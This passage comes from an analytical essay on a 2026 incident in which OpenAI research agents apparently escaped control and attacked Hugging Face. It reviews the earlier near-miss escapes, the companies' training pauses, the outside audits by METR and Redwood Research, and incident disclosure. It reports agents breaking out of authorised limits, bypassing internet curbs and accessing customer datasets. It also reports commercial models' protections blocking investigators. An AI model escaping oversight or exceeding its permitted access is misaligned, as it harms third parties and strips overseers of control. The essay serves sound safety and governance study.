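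California's attorney general argues in a lawsuit that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to run models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. That would mean OpenAI took a deliberate risk, which Vaughan denied NASA did with Challenger. The events of May and June support the claim that another escape was foreseeable. They do not show what OpenAI's leaders knew, since the company says its leaders had not learned how important the agents' messages were.

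### What the companies did next

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model. In August it also paused the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release; this pause lasted two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped its external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

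These pauses followed new information about safety, so they count as learning by Barkett and colleagues' test. The restart is harder to judge. OpenAI resumed its largest run two days after publishing its report on the incident, and AFP reported that the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI had changed its controls by then, but the next escape came 23 days after the restart.

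OpenAI went further after that escape, pausing other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A company that had come to accept such behaviour as normal would probably have released the model. These decisions are the best evidence against applying Vaughan's explanation to OpenAI without qualification, though they cover only a few months.

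The company's new rules also reverse the burden of proof that Vaughan found at NASA. Staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. But if California's account of 20 September is right, people took far longer than 30 minutes to stop that run.

Inviting METR and Redwood Research was another real change, because outsiders saw the agents' unedited reasoning within weeks of the attack. But they could not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate, how it had handled the earlier warnings or whether its planned repairs would work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) had argued months earlier that outside auditors should assess a company's decisions and internal use of AI as well as its models. By that standard, the investigation covered the agents well but hardly examined the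 organisation, for which the public has mostly OpenAI's own account.

### Which warnings changed practice

The escapes of May and June were near-misses, and people noticed some of them. They led to one narrow repair to the store, and that repair failed within days. The July attack led to far more changes, but only after it had harmed another company. Sagan found the same pattern in nuclear forces, which seldom changed anything until something had failed.

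Safeguards only partly explain why the damage in July was limited. Hugging Face reported that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, and it shut out the remaining agents. By then most of the agents had already stopped, including all the main coordinators that METR identified. A large share had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR could not find out why.

One safeguard even slowed the response. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' protections could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead used a Chinese open-weight model on their own machines, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to its programme for cyber defenders, which removes this obstacle only for that company.

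Other companies can learn only from incidents they hear about. California says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing but had made only 27 cases public. IBTimes UK notes that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. But if the figure is accurate, at least two thirds of the cases were unavailable to outsiders who might have recognised the same fault in their own tests. METR wants AI companies to log every such incident and investigate the most serious ones for the motives behind them, preferably with independent researchers.
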